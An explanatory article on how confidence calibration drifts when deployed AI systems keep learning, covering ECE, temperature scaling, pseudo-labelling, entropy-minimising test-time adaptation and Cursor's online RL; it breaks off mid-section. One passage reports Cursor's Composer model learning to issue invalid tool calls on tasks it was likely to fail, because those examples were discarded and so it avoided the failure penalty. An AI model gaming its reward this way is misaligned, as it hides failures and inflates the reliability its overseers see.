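# How calibration drifts when deployed AI systems keep learning from their own experience

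## What calibration is, and how deployed systems learn

A prediction system is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a weather service is calibrated, rain falls on about 70% of the days to which it gives a 70% chance of rain. Image classifiers, diagnostic tools and language models attach similar numbers to their outputs, and people or programs use those numbers to decide which outputs to act on. Calibration is a property of one version of a model on one stream of inputs. Calibration drift occurs when a model keeps learning after deployment and its confidence moves away from its accuracy, which can happen even if the accuracy doesn't change.

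### Measuring the match

A classifier such as an image-recognition network first computes a raw score, called a logit, for every possible answer. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. If z(k) is the logit for answer k, the probability of that answer is exp(z(k)) divided by the sum of exp(z(j)) over all the answers j. The classifier predicts the answer with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. For a language model, researchers may instead measure confidence as the probability of the generated answer, or as the share of repeated samples that agree on it.

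Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration by an equation that must hold for every value p between 0 and 1:

P(prediction is right, given confidence = p) = p

Of 100 predictions a calibrated model makes at confidence 0.8, 80 should turn out right. No finite sample can test this at every confidence level, because confidence varies continuously and few predictions share exactly the same value. The usual procedure is therefore to sort predictions into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers there. A reliability diagram plots the result, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. A calibrated model follows the diagonal, and an overconfident one falls below it. The diagram doesn't show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap may come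 from only a handful of cases.

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = Σ (n(m) / n) × |acc(m) − conf(m)|

Here n(m) is the number of predictions in bin m, n is the total number of predictions, and acc(m) and conf(m) are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. The best possible ECE is zero. ECE depends somewhat on where the bin edges fall, and overconfident and underconfident predictions can cancel out inside a wide bin. A common cross-check is the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) uses the Brier score to confirm that its findings do not depend on the choice of ECE.

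### An update that changes only the confidence

Suppose a deployed system makes 1,000 predictions that fall into two groups. An update then raises the system's confidence levels without changing any of its answers.

| Group | Predictions | Right | Accuracy | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher confidence | 600 | 540 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Lower confidence | 400 | 240 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

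Before the update, the gaps are 0.05 and 0.10, so ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. Afterwards, the gaps are 0.09 and 0.25, so ECE is 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.154. Accuracy is 0.78 throughout, so an operator who tracks only accuracy would not notice the increase in ECE.

Suppose the system acts alone whenever its confidence exceeds 0.8 and passes every other case to a person. Before the update, it acts 600 times and makes 60 errors. After the update, it acts on all 1,000 predictions and makes 220 errors, 160 of them on cases that a person used to check. With a threshold of 0.9, the same update would not have changed what the system did, because 0.85 is still too low, but ECE would still have more than doubled. The harm comes through the rule that turns confidence into action, so nobody can tell how much harm a rise in ECE causes without knowing the threshold.

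Rules of this kind are common. Guo and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic network that hands control to doctors when its confidence is low. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain cite Parth Thakkar's 2022 finding that GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, scored each potential suggestion and didn't show it if the score was below 15%.

### Temperature and discrimination

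The simplest way to correct overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one number T, the temperature, before the softmax. T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Raising T above 1 makes them more even, and at very high values the probability of each of K possible answers approaches 1/K. Lowering T below 1 concentrates probability on the top answer. A developer chooses the T that minimises the negative log-likelihood, which is the average of −log(probability of the true answer), on a calibration set of labelled examples kept out of training. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change which logit is largest, so the predicted answers and accuracy stay the same.

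Guo and colleagues tried this on image and text classifiers. A 110-layer network that sorts small photographs into 100 classes had an ECE of 16.5%, and fitting a single temperature on 5,000 held-out images reduced it to 1.3%. A correction that used a full matrix of weights instead of one number overfitted the calibration set and raised the ECE from 16.5% to 25.5%.

They also offer an explanation for the overconfidence, without claiming causality. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its training loss by raising its confidence. In one of their runs, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the network was overfitting on log-likelihood, so its accuracy improved as its probabilities got worse. This kind of overconfidence is common enough that the best temperature is typically above 1, according to *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction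 of Deep Classifiers* (2024).

In the worked example, if each question has two possible answers, the best single temperature after the update is about 2.3. It lowers the confidences to 0.88 and 0.68 and reduces ECE to 0.044, lower than before the update. The system again takes 600 actions and makes 60 errors.

That repair works because the update did not harm discrimination, meaning how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In the example, AUROC is 0.71 both before and after the update because the group of 600 still ranks above the group of 400. The Brier score reflects both discrimination and calibration, and it rises from 0.156 to 0.180. In both scores, 0.150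 comes from the mix of right and wrong answers within the groups. The rest, which rises from 0.006 to 0.030, comes from miscalibration.

A different update might leave the original confidences of 0.95 and 0.70 in place but spread the errors evenly across both groups. The system still gets 780 answers right, but each group is now right 78% of the time. AUROC drops to 0.5, and the number of errors among the 600 actions above the cut-off rises from 60 to 132. Changing the temperature can't fix this, because it doesn't move any errors out of the high-confidence group. The developer could have the system report 0.78 for every answer, which would make it perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding what to check. Restoring the ranking takes more training or a return to the old model, whereas an update that only sharpened the confidences can be corrected with a new temperature and some labelled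 examples.

With more than two possible answers, changing the temperature can shift AUROC slightly in either direction without changing any prediction, because it can change how questions rank by confidence. Suppose a model puts 0.60 and 0.40 on two answers to question A, while on question B it puts 0.55 on one answer and spreads the other 0.45 evenly over ten more. Halving the temperature raises its confidence to 0.69 on A and 0.94 on B, so B now ranks above A.

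Guo and colleagues also assume that the calibration set and the later test inputs come from the same distribution, and they hold the network's weights fixed during the fit. A system that learns in deployment may violate both assumptions. The same problem can affect anything else a developer has tuned to the old model's outputs, including conformal prediction, which outputs a set of answers built to contain the true one at a chosen rate.

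### Where the learning signal comes from

Whether an update inflates confidence depends a good deal on what the system learns from. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, sort methods that learn during deployment by their feedback signal. A somewhat coarser division, with stored memories set apart, is enough to organise the evidence on calibration:

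- Delayed true outcomes: the system makes a prediction, the world settles the matter later, and the pair becomes a training example.
- The system's own labels: the model makes predictions on unlabelled inputs and then trains on those predictions as if they were true. Such a prediction is called a pseudo-label.
- The system's own certainty or votes: the model trains to make its outputs less spread out, or it samples several answers to a question and reinforces the ones that agree with the majority.
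- Stored memories: the weights stay fixed, and the system writes notes about past interactions and puts them into the input of later ones.

True outcomes come from outside the model, so they can show that its answers are wrong. In the example's group of 400, they would mark 160 answers as wrong, and training on these outcomes would tend to lower the confidence towards 0.60. The model's own labels would mark all 400 as right. Votes are a less extreme case because a majority can mark a single sample as wrong, but both come from the same model and may share its mistakes.

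Predictive maintenance, where a model forecasts which machines need attention, is a natural setting for learning from outcomes. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studied five years of Bosch data covering 25 product configurations. New configurations kept arriving while the old ones stayed in operation, and the volume of sensor data made it impractical to keep everything and retrain from scratch. Methods designed to learn continually without losing earlier knowledge cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to alternatives such as ordinary fine-tuning. This result concerns predictive performance and cost, and the worked example shows that calibration can drift even when those hold up.

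A user's verdict also comes from outside the model, but it records whether the user accepted the output, which is slightly different from whether the output was correct. Programmers accept some faulty code and reject some that works. A model that learns from their choices may end up with confidence that tracks how often its code is accepted rather than how often it is correct.

### What learns from live use in late 2026

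The best-known AI systems mostly do not change their weights in response to use. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, January 2026) describes a large language model as being trained, frozen, evaluated and then deployed. Developers may collect feedback and train a successor, but the model that people are talking to learns nothing from them. S&P Global (2026) says the same of most deployed generative systems, and Lawfare says it of frontier models. Some research designs do update part of their weights during use, and Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* covers two from Google. In Titans, a small memory module adjusts itself when the model receives surprising input. In Nested Learning, some layers change fast and others slowly. The model built on Nested Learning had at most 1.3 billion parameters, a small fraction of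 the estimated size of a flagship model.

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, is the clearest public exception. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. According to Jackson and colleagues, Cursor trains it on which suggestions users accept and reject, and needs only 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a new version and gather the data for the next step. One model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

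Tab has no separate filter like Copilot's. In Jackson and colleagues' simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, showing a suggestion scores 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average. A model that maximises reward will therefore show a suggestion only when it estimates that p is above 25%. This rule is part of the model's weights, so each update can change it even if nobody changes a setting.

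Cursor has since extended the approach to Composer, a model that carries out larger coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects billions of tokens of user interactions with the current version, turns them into rewards, adjusts all the weights, runs a set of evaluations, and deploys the new version if nothing has got significantly worse. In live comparisons, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

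Composer still technically fits the Oxford description, because each version stays fixed while people use it and is tested before release. But the interval between versions has shrunk from months to hours. Niu and colleagues would probably class such a loop as training, since the improvement arrives through a separate pipeline. The label matters little for calibration, because a cut-off fitted on Monday's model is applied to a different model on Tuesday. Jackson and colleagues describe pre-release checks for regressions on coding evaluations but mention no check on confidence.

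Live feedback can also omit failures. Cursor at first discarded any training example in which Composer issued an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. The model learned to issue invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Before the fix, anyone who measured calibration on the remaining examples would have overestimated the model's reliability.

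Other products update from use in less visible ways. Baseten, which supplies infrastructure for running models, reports that its partner Trajectory continuously retrains models on production traces, the logs of what a deployed system did. Recommendation services have done something similar for longer. Amazon Personalize, a commercial recommender from AWS, periodically retrains its model in full on users' behaviour and keeps serving the old version until the new one is ready. Factory software is moving in the same direction. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) describes MVTec's continual-learning feature for image recognition on changing production lines.

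Stored memory is probably the most widespread form of deployed learning, if it counts as learning. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* includes it because real use produces a lasting change in how the system behaves. In 2026 OpenAI began to roll out a new version of a background process, designed for hundreds of millions of users, that synthesises notes from a user's past ChatGPT conversations. Such notes can go wrong in ways that affect confidence. In an example from OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a user mentions being in Singapore, and after the trip ends the model answers a request for takeaway food with a list of Singapore restaurants. Some models also give too much weight to notes that are irrelevant to the question. *When Memories Get Good* reports this problem in Kimi K2.5 and finds it much reduced in newer models. Because the weights haven't changed,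 a test of the model without its notes would miss both faults. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an operator can simply delete a bad document, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a bad pattern from a model's weights. This is one reason the Initiative wants learning models re-evaluated whenever they drift too far from their tested state.

Products that learn from a model's own labels, certainty or votes are much harder to find. None of the companies above reports updating a live model this way, but AI companies publish little about their training, and some may do it without announcing it. The research literature on the method is large. It is attractive because true outcomes arrive late and human labels cost money, while a model's own predictions come free with every input.

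## Classifiers that learn from their own predictions on unlabelled data

Pseudo-labelling is the simplest way to train a classifier on its own predictions. A developer first trains the classifier on the available labelled examples. The classifier then predicts the class of each unlabelled input, and the training program keeps the predictions whose confidence passes a threshold, such as 0.95. The program trains the classifier on these pseudo-labels, then repeats the prediction and training steps with the updated classifier.

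Training on pseudo-labels can work very well. *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) takes the pseudo-label from a lightly altered copy of an image and trains the network to predict that label on a heavily distorted copy. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, the network reached 94.93% accuracy with 250 labelled images and 88.61% with only 40 (four per class).

### The push from a pseudo-label

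Consider a classifier with two classes and a single logit z. The sigmoid function turns z into the probability of the positive class, p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). When z is above zero, the classifier predicts the positive class, so its pseudo-label is 1. The usual training loss for that label is L = −log p. Since dp/dz = p(1 − p), the slope of the loss is

dL/dz = −(1/p) × p(1 − p) = −(1 − p)

Gradient descent moves z against the slope, so a step of size η raises z by η(1 − p). This increase doesn't depend on the true class, so right and wrong answers at the same confidence get the same increase. When z is below zero, the pseudo-label is 0 and z falls by ηp, which also makes the classifier more confident in its current answer. With η = 1, sixteen steps raise the confidence in an answer from 0.80 to just over 0.95. The steps shrink as p approaches 1, but they keep raising z.

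True labels behave differently. Suppose a group of inputs shares one logit, and a share q of the group really is positive. Training on true labels moves z by η(q − p) on average, so the movement stops when p = q, which is where the classifier is calibrated. Now suppose that a fraction f of the training examples carry true labels and the rest carry pseudo-labels of 1. The average step becomes

η × [f(q − p) + (1 − f)(1 − p)]

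and the movement stops at p = 1 − f(1 − q). If the classifier is right on 60% of the group, its confidence settles at 0.996 when 1% of the examples have true labels, and at 0.936 when 16% do. True labels hold the confidence below certainty, but a small share of them leaves it far above 0.60.

A real network computes all its logits from the same weights, so training on one image changes its predictions on others. Pseudo-labels can correct mistakes only because of this interaction. The formula gives only the direction of the push from each example, so measuring the combined effect on a network requires experiments.

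Developers use the confidence threshold to keep wrong labels out, but it removes only low-confidence errors. In the previous section's worked example, a threshold of 0.9 would let in 60 wrong labels at first, and another 160 in the next round if training raised the confidence of the remaining predictions above 0.9.

The accuracy of the accepted pseudo-labels equals their average confidence minus their average overconfidence, so it is at least the threshold minus that overconfidence. *CaliMatch* (2025) bounds the effect of the remaining errors on training. If at most a share ε of a batch has wrong pseudo-labels, and each wrong label distorts the gradient by at most B, the total distortion is at most Bε times the batch size. ε is small while the classifier is well calibrated, but each round of pseudo-labelling may change the calibration, and ε with it. *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding*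 (2026) describes the usual justification for thresholds as heuristic, although they work in practice. It also derives the bias that any threshold introduces when an analyst runs a regression on the pseudo-labelled data.

### Confirmation bias and its early remedies

In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) studied confirmation bias, which occurs when a network fits its own wrong pseudo-labels. They measured the certainty of wrong predictions by how far the predicted probabilities departed from an even spread over the classes. With plain pseudo-labelling, this certainty rose sharply during training.

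They tried several remedies together. Their pseudo-labels were soft: each was the network's full set of probabilities from the previous pass through the data instead of a single class. Training on a soft label identical to the current prediction does not change the network, so they added a penalty on spread-out predictions to move it towards definite answers. They also penalised putting every image in the same class.

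They also used mixup, which trains the network on blends of two examples. For a mixing weight δ between 0 and 1,

x = δ × x(1) + (1 − δ) × x(2)

y = δ × y(1) + (1 − δ) × y(2)

where x stands for the images and y for their labels. If a blend is 70% cat and 30% dog, its label is 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog, and a network that answers "cat" with near certainty pays for it in the loss. This discourages extreme probabilities.

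Their last remedy was to set a minimum number of labelled images in each training batch. With 500 labelled images in CIFAR-10, a batch of 100 contained only one labelled image on average. The table gives the validation error, in per cent, with the minimum set at 16.

| Training method | 500 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labelling | 52.44 | 11.40 |
| Minimum of 16 labelled images | 35.08 | 10.90 |
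| Mixup | 32.10 | 7.16 |
| Mixup and minimum of 16 | 13.68 | 6.90 |

Training on the 500 labelled images alone, in a somewhat different setup, gave a test error of about 44%. Plain pseudo-labelling may therefore have been worse than ignoring the unlabelled images. With 4,000 labels, the problem was much milder.

The gradient formula helps to explain why a few true labels have such a large effect. At a confidence of 0.95, a pseudo-label raises the logit by 0.05η, while a true label that contradicts the prediction lowers it by 0.95η, which is 19 times as much. But raising the minimum to 64 labelled images increased the error to 19.40%, presumably because the network saw the same 500 images too often. How well the remedies worked also depended on the network. Wide ResNet-28-2 still had an error of 29.50% with mixup and the minimum of 16, and Arazo and colleagues needed random deactivation of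 units and more image distortion to reduce it to 10.94%.

### What later work found

Wrong pseudo-labels seem to do the most harm early in training. Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022), in *Training from a Better Start Point*, trained a small network on artificial two-dimensional data with FlexMatch, a successor to FixMatch that adjusts its thresholds during training. The final pseudo-labels were about equally accurate with 5, 10 or 20 labels per class but much less accurate with 2, so the bias appeared abruptly rather than in proportion to the missing labels. After the first 25 of 200 training iterations, the network corrected few of its remaining wrong pseudo-labels. Adding better pseudo-labels, obtained by clustering the data, helped most at the very start. A deployed classifier usually starts out much stronger than this network, but a sudden change in its inputs could cause the same problem.

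Standard benchmarks may also make pseudo-labelling look safer than it is, since their classes are balanced and fairly distinct. Gilhuber, Hvingelby and colleagues (2023), in *How To Overcome Confirmation Bias in Semi-Supervised Image Classification By Active Learning*, altered handwritten digits in ways that resemble real data. In one version half the classes had only about a tenth of their images, in another 95% of the digits were ambiguous, and in a third near-copies of a few images dominated each class. Confirmation bias hurt accuracy in all three. Labelling more images at random didn't fix it, and the results were sometimes worse than training on the labelled images alone. Choosing which images to label, for example those the network was least certain about, worked much better. An operator with a small labelling budget should probably spend it this way to correct the model. A random sample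 is still the natural choice for measuring calibration, because hard cases would make the model look worse than it is on ordinary traffic.

Pseudo-labels have mixed effects on measured calibration, although confirmation bias might suggest that they would worsen it. *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration* (2021) reports four experiments with pseudo-labels on image classifiers, in which ECE fell in two and rose in two. Using mixup in the last stage of training lowered ECE both where pseudo-labels had reduced it and where they had increased it. A fall in ECE is compatible with the derivation above, because the gap between accuracy and confidence shrinks if pseudo-labels raise accuracy by more than they raise confidence.

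FixMatch's fixed high threshold improves accuracy but makes calibration worse, according to *CalibrateMix* (2025). The damage is at least partly avoidable. *Do not trust what you trust* (2024) adds a penalty term to FixMatch, FlexMatch and a related method called FreeMatch, and reports that ECE fell by as much as 6 to 7 percentage points in several cases and the error rate by up to 4. *On the Importance of Calibration in Semi-supervised Learning* (2022) found that the more accurate versions of FixMatch, and of another method called PAWS, tended to be better calibrated. Those versions differed in settings that affect more than calibration, so the correlation alone can't show that better calibration caused the better accuracy.

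Calibration matters here because the threshold selects predictions by their confidence scores. *ADAPT* (2025) applies pseudo-labelling to malware detectors, which must handle programs that keep changing, and uses mixup to improve the scores before thresholding. *CoVar* (2026) considers both the top score and how the model distributes the remaining probability. Two predictions at 0.90 may deserve different treatment if one puts the remaining 0.10 on a single class and the other spreads it over many.

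With a strict threshold, a model can also avoid errors but learn very little. *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (2026) used a threshold of 0.95 on photographs of clouds. The accepted pseudo-labels were highly accurate, but training on them gave limited improvements. The threshold mostly selected visually distinctive skies that the model already classified with confidence, and left out the ambiguous scenes with mixed clouds. The limited improvements are also consistent with the gradient formula, in which each pseudo-label with a confidence above 0.95 moves the logit by less than a twentieth of η.

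### Minimising entropy

A deployed classifier can also learn from its own certainty without turning predictions into labels. *Tent* (2020) introduced the best-known method of this kind for test-time adaptation, which means updating a deployed model on the unlabelled inputs it receives. Tent measures how spread out a prediction is by its entropy,

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

where the sum runs over the classes. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and it is highest when every class has the same share. For each incoming batch, Tent makes its predictions, computes their entropy and takes a gradient step that reduces it. It changes only the parameters that rescale and shift the network's internal features. In a vision model with about 86 million parameters, that can mean around 40,000.

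With two classes, H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). Its derivative with respect to p is −log(p / (1 − p)), and because p is the sigmoid of z, that logarithm is simply z. Multiplying by dp/dz gives

dH/dz = −z p(1 − p)

A gradient step therefore adds ηz p(1 − p) to z. This term has the same sign as z, so every step moves z away from zero, whatever the true class is. If z is exactly zero it doesn't change, but any small departure from zero grows.

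The push is strongest at a confidence of about 0.82. At 0.95 it is still 0.14η, nearly three times the push from a pseudo-label at that confidence. Entropy minimisation therefore keeps sharpening predictions that already have fairly high confidence. With more than two classes, it raises the logit of any class whose probability is above exp(−H) and lowers the others.

### How accuracy rises and then collapses

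Entropy minimisation can change a model's answers only because images share parameters, and could never do so if each image's logit were adjusted separately. Suppose fog has lowered all the logits of a two-class model by the same amount, and three images now have logits of 1, −0.2 and −5. The first two belong to the positive class and the third to the negative class, so the model gets the second wrong. Suppose also that adaptation can change only one number, b, which the model adds to every logit.

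The entropy formula gives pushes of 0.197, −0.050 and −0.033 for the three images. Their sum is positive, so b rises, and once it passes 0.2 the model classifies all three correctly. b settles at about 3.1, where the confidences are 0.98, 0.95 and 0.87. The wrong prediction pushed b down, but the correct prediction at 1 pushed it up by more. The method relies on this pattern. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) explains that it assumes predictions with lower entropy are more often correct.

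The same arithmetic can also ruin a working classifier. Take nine positive images with a logit of 1 and one negative image with a logit of −5, all of which the model classifies correctly. The combined push from the nine is stronger than the push from the one at every value of b, so b keeps rising until the negative image's logit crosses zero. All ten images then push b up, and the model classifies every image as positive with growing confidence.

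Han, Na and Hwang (2025), in *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, describe this collapse in networks with many classes. If a network predicts the same class for every image with full confidence, its predictions have zero entropy, which is the lowest possible value of the training objective. They ran several methods on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes with 15 types of artificial corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. They applied the corruptions one after another without resetting the model.

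Plain pseudo-labelling had a lower error rate than the unadapted model on each of the first nine corruptions. On the tenth, fog, its error rate was 93.8%, up from 45.7% on the ninth. It was above 98% on each of the remaining five, including brightness changes, where the unadapted model's error rate was only 26.4%. The error rates on the first nine corruptions gave little warning of this, which is one reason to have separate alarms for collapse.

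Tent remained stable on the same sequence and lowered the average error rate from 55.8% to 51.0%. Han and colleagues attribute the stability of such methods to a low learning rate, which also limits how much they can adapt. In a different test, where the classes arrived in very uneven proportions, Tent raised average accuracy from 29.9% to 52.9%, but its accuracy on images with artificial snow fell from 15.8% to 3.5%. This drop resembles the nine-to-one example and isn't visible in the average.

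The standard defence is to skip inputs whose predictions have high entropy. Like a confidence threshold, this removes uncertain predictions but keeps confident mistakes. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* adds that high-entropy inputs are not always harmful, so the filter may also discard useful ones.

### How far calibration moves

In *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) give the clearest evidence that adaptation itself inflates confidence. They ran Tent on the Gaussian-noise images from CIFAR-10C, a corrupted version of CIFAR-10. Calibration error rose steadily as the updates continued, and ended three times as high as it started. Because the kind and strength of the noise stayed the same throughout, a change in the inputs can't explain the increase.

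They also tried the opposite arrangement, with a fixed model and a changing series of corruptions. Calibration error then fluctuated substantially, rather than climbing as it had under entropy minimisation. It was around 20% for both the first and the last 1,000 images, but the reliability diagrams for the two sets looked very different. The threefold increase under entropy minimisation comes from one method on one corruption, however, and the results of other experiments are less uniform.

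Han and colleagues found that adapting models on ImageNet-C tended to raise ECE as it improved accuracy. The unadapted vision transformer had an ECE of 5.3% and an error rate of 55.8%. Tent raised ECE to 12.6%. SAR, which filters out unreliable inputs and favours more stable solutions, had an ECE of 10.3% and an error rate of 45.2%. ViDA, which uses a second, slowly changing copy of the model, had an ECE of 14.6% and an error rate of 43.4%.

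The paper's own method, ranked entropy minimisation, did better on both measures, with an ECE of 8.7% and an error rate of 39.2%. It hides increasing portions of the object in an image and trains the network to give similar answers for the partly hidden versions. It also requires the prediction on a fuller image to be at least as certain as the prediction on a more heavily hidden one. The network thus reduces entropy according to how much of the object is visible, instead of sharpening every prediction alike. Adaptation took about 17 minutes, against 9 for Tent and nearly 55 for ViDA. ECE still ended 3.4 points above the original model's, which is a reasonable trade for 16.6 points of accuracy if the operator can recalibrate.

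Han, Yang and Kim (2026) found in *Contrastive Residual Energy Test-time Adaptation* that Tent had lower ECE than the unadapted model on all three datasets, which seems at first to contradict the discussion above. The table gives their figures at the highest severity of corruption, with error relative to the unadapted model (set at 100) and ECE in per cent.

| Method | Relative error, CIFAR-10-C | ECE, CIFAR-10-C | ECE, CIFAR-100-C | ECE, TinyImageNet-C |
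|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted model | 100 | 10.18 | 17.71 | 16.17 |
| BN Adapt | 87.4 | 4.85 | 8.32 | 13.66 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 84.9 | 10.10 | 23.81 | 30.95 |
| Tent | 73.9 | 5.49 | 8.93 | 13.82 |
| SAR | 81.4 | 4.79 | 8.31 | 13.72 |
| TEA | 73.2 | 3.83 | 7.68 | 13.84 |
| CRETTA | 71.3 | 4.15 | 7.99 | 13.52 |

The BN Adapt row resolves the conflict. These networks use batch normalisation, which standardises internal features by their mean and spread. BN Adapt replaces the mean and spread stored from training with those of the incoming batch, and it has no training objective. This correction brings most of the improvement in calibration. Tent makes the same correction and then adds its entropy steps, which raise ECE again by 0.2 to 0.6 points but lower the relative error on CIFAR-10-C from 87.4 to 73.9.

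Tent can therefore leave a model better calibrated than it was before adaptation, even though its entropy-minimisation steps push the model towards overconfidence. Nam and colleagues compared early and late stages of adaptation. The correction from batch normalisation had already taken effect by the early stage, so they saw mainly the later rise in ECE. The vision transformer on ImageNet-C doesn't use batch normalisation and couldn't benefit from this correction, which probably explains why its ECE only rose, although neither paper tests this. The size of the rise probably also depends on the learning rate and the number of updates.

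On TinyImageNet-C, a smaller relative of ImageNet-C, pseudo-labelling nearly doubled ECE, from 16.17% to 30.95%, while its relative error was 99.4. The model became far more confident but hardly any more accurate. In the same experiments, EATA, which skips high-entropy inputs, matched BN Adapt on CIFAR-10-C to two decimal places in both error and ECE. Its filter may have rejected nearly every input, in which case EATA would have stayed calibrated only because it hardly learned.

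TEA and CRETTA, the two methods with the lowest ECE on the CIFAR datasets, use a quantity called energy instead of rewarding certainty. Energy is low when the sum of the exponentials of a model's logits is high, and it serves as a measure of how typical an input is under the model. TEA makes the test images more typical by comparing them with artificial samples, which take a lot of computation to generate. CRETTA instead compares them with a small store of training images and with the original model's energies. Its updates weaken once the test images have lower energy than the stored ones, and Tent has no such mechanism. When Han and colleagues removed the comparison and only lowered the energy of the test images, ECE on CIFAR-100-C rose from 7.99% to 11.61%, which is worse than Tent's.

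A method with low ECE on one dataset could have high ECE on another. At the end of adaptation on ImageNet-C, CRETTA had an ECE of 2.69%, Tent 4.85% and TEA 7.21%. On a dataset that mixes photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, CRETTA and Tent were both badly miscalibrated, with ECEs of 35.99% and 43.23%. CRETTA's developers reported these comparisons, so small differences between methods deserve little weight.

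### Objectives that can lower confidence

Entropy minimisation can inflate confidence even without a long stream of inputs. In *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration*, Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) studied CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with short texts such as "a photo of a cat". Test-time prompt tuning keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts a numerical version of the text for each test image. It makes many altered copies of the image, averages the most confident predictions, and minimises the entropy of that average.

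Across ten datasets, this raised CLIP's average accuracy from 63.41% to 64.62% and its average ECE from 4.67% to 11.67%. ECE rose because entropy fell almost as much on images the model got wrong (0.44 on average) as on images it got right (0.50). This is very close to the indiscriminate sharpening that the two-class formula predicts. On a dataset of textures, the model's wrong answers had an average confidence of 0.609.

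Choi and colleagues replaced the entropy objective with one that compares two predictions. Let p be the prediction on the original image and a the average prediction on the altered copies. The new loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

L = Σ a(k) log(a(k) / p(k))

A gradient step moves the original image's logit for each class k in proportion to a(k) − p(k), which can be negative for the top class. If the copies give conflicting answers, their average, a, is spread out, and the model becomes less confident in its original answer. If they agree, it becomes more confident, but only until p matches a. The method also adjusts the temperature of each copy's prediction before averaging, so that confident copies count for more.

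Average ECE fell to 3.65%, below that of untouched CLIP, and accuracy rose to 65.71%. Entropy now increased by about 0.14 on wrong answers and decreased by 0.25 on right ones. On the texture dataset, the average confidence of wrong answers was 0.355. Most of the reduction in ECE came from changing the objective, which brought it to 6.18% without the temperature adjustment. Calibration was still worse than untouched CLIP's on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, where ECE was 9.56%, compared with 7.40% before any tuning.

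Choi and colleagues regard the entropy objective as the fundamental source of the problem. Their measurements support this view but don't show that a developer must abandon the objective. O-TPT, an earlier method, keeps it and adds a term that separates the numerical representations of the classes. Its average ECE was 4.46%, slightly below unmodified CLIP's, and its accuracy was 64.12%. A strong enough opposing term can evidently cancel most of the inflation, with some loss of accuracy.

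Agreement between a network's answers on altered copies of an input can also correct its reported confidence without further training. Niu and colleagues treat this agreement as a separate kind of feedback signal from entropy. Nam and colleagues' method, SICL, takes an image's features from the network's first layer and makes 20 versions with random changes to their overall mean and spread, which roughly correspond to changes in lighting and texture. The share of versions that keep the original answer becomes the initial confidence. SICL then repeats the test with distorted image content. If the answer still doesn't change, the network is probably relying on the wrong things, and SICL lowers the confidence.

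With Tent running on CIFAR-10-C, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 22.7% using a temperature fitted before adaptation and 6.4% using SICL. When the corruptions changed during a run on CIFAR-100-C, the ECE was 51.7% with the old temperature and 6.6% with SICL. SICL had the lowest ECE in 63 of 72 settings, but the old temperature was better in some of the others. For example, with the adaptation method SoTTA on CIFAR-100-C under a fixed corruption, the ECE was 6.0% with the old temperature and 7.7% with SICL.

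SICL changes only the confidence that the system reports. Tent still trains on the network's own probabilities, which keep sharpening, so SICL can't prevent a collapse. SICL also can't detect a mistake that persists through all 20 changes of style and disappears only when the content is distorted, because the wrong answer looks just as stable as a correct one. Finding such a mistake requires a true label.

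## Language models fine-tuned on their own answers

A pseudo-label is the model's top answer, so training on it always raises confidence in that answer. Language models usually sample their text instead, so an answer with a probability of 0.2 appears about a fifth of the time. On average, training on such samples doesn't push the model towards certainty, although with common training shortcuts it does.

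### Exact samples and the zero gradient

Suppose a model gives answer A with probability p and answer B with probability 1 − p, using a single logit as before. Training on A raises the logit by η(1 − p), and training on B lowers it by ηp. Since the model samples A with probability p, the average step is

η × [p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p] = 0

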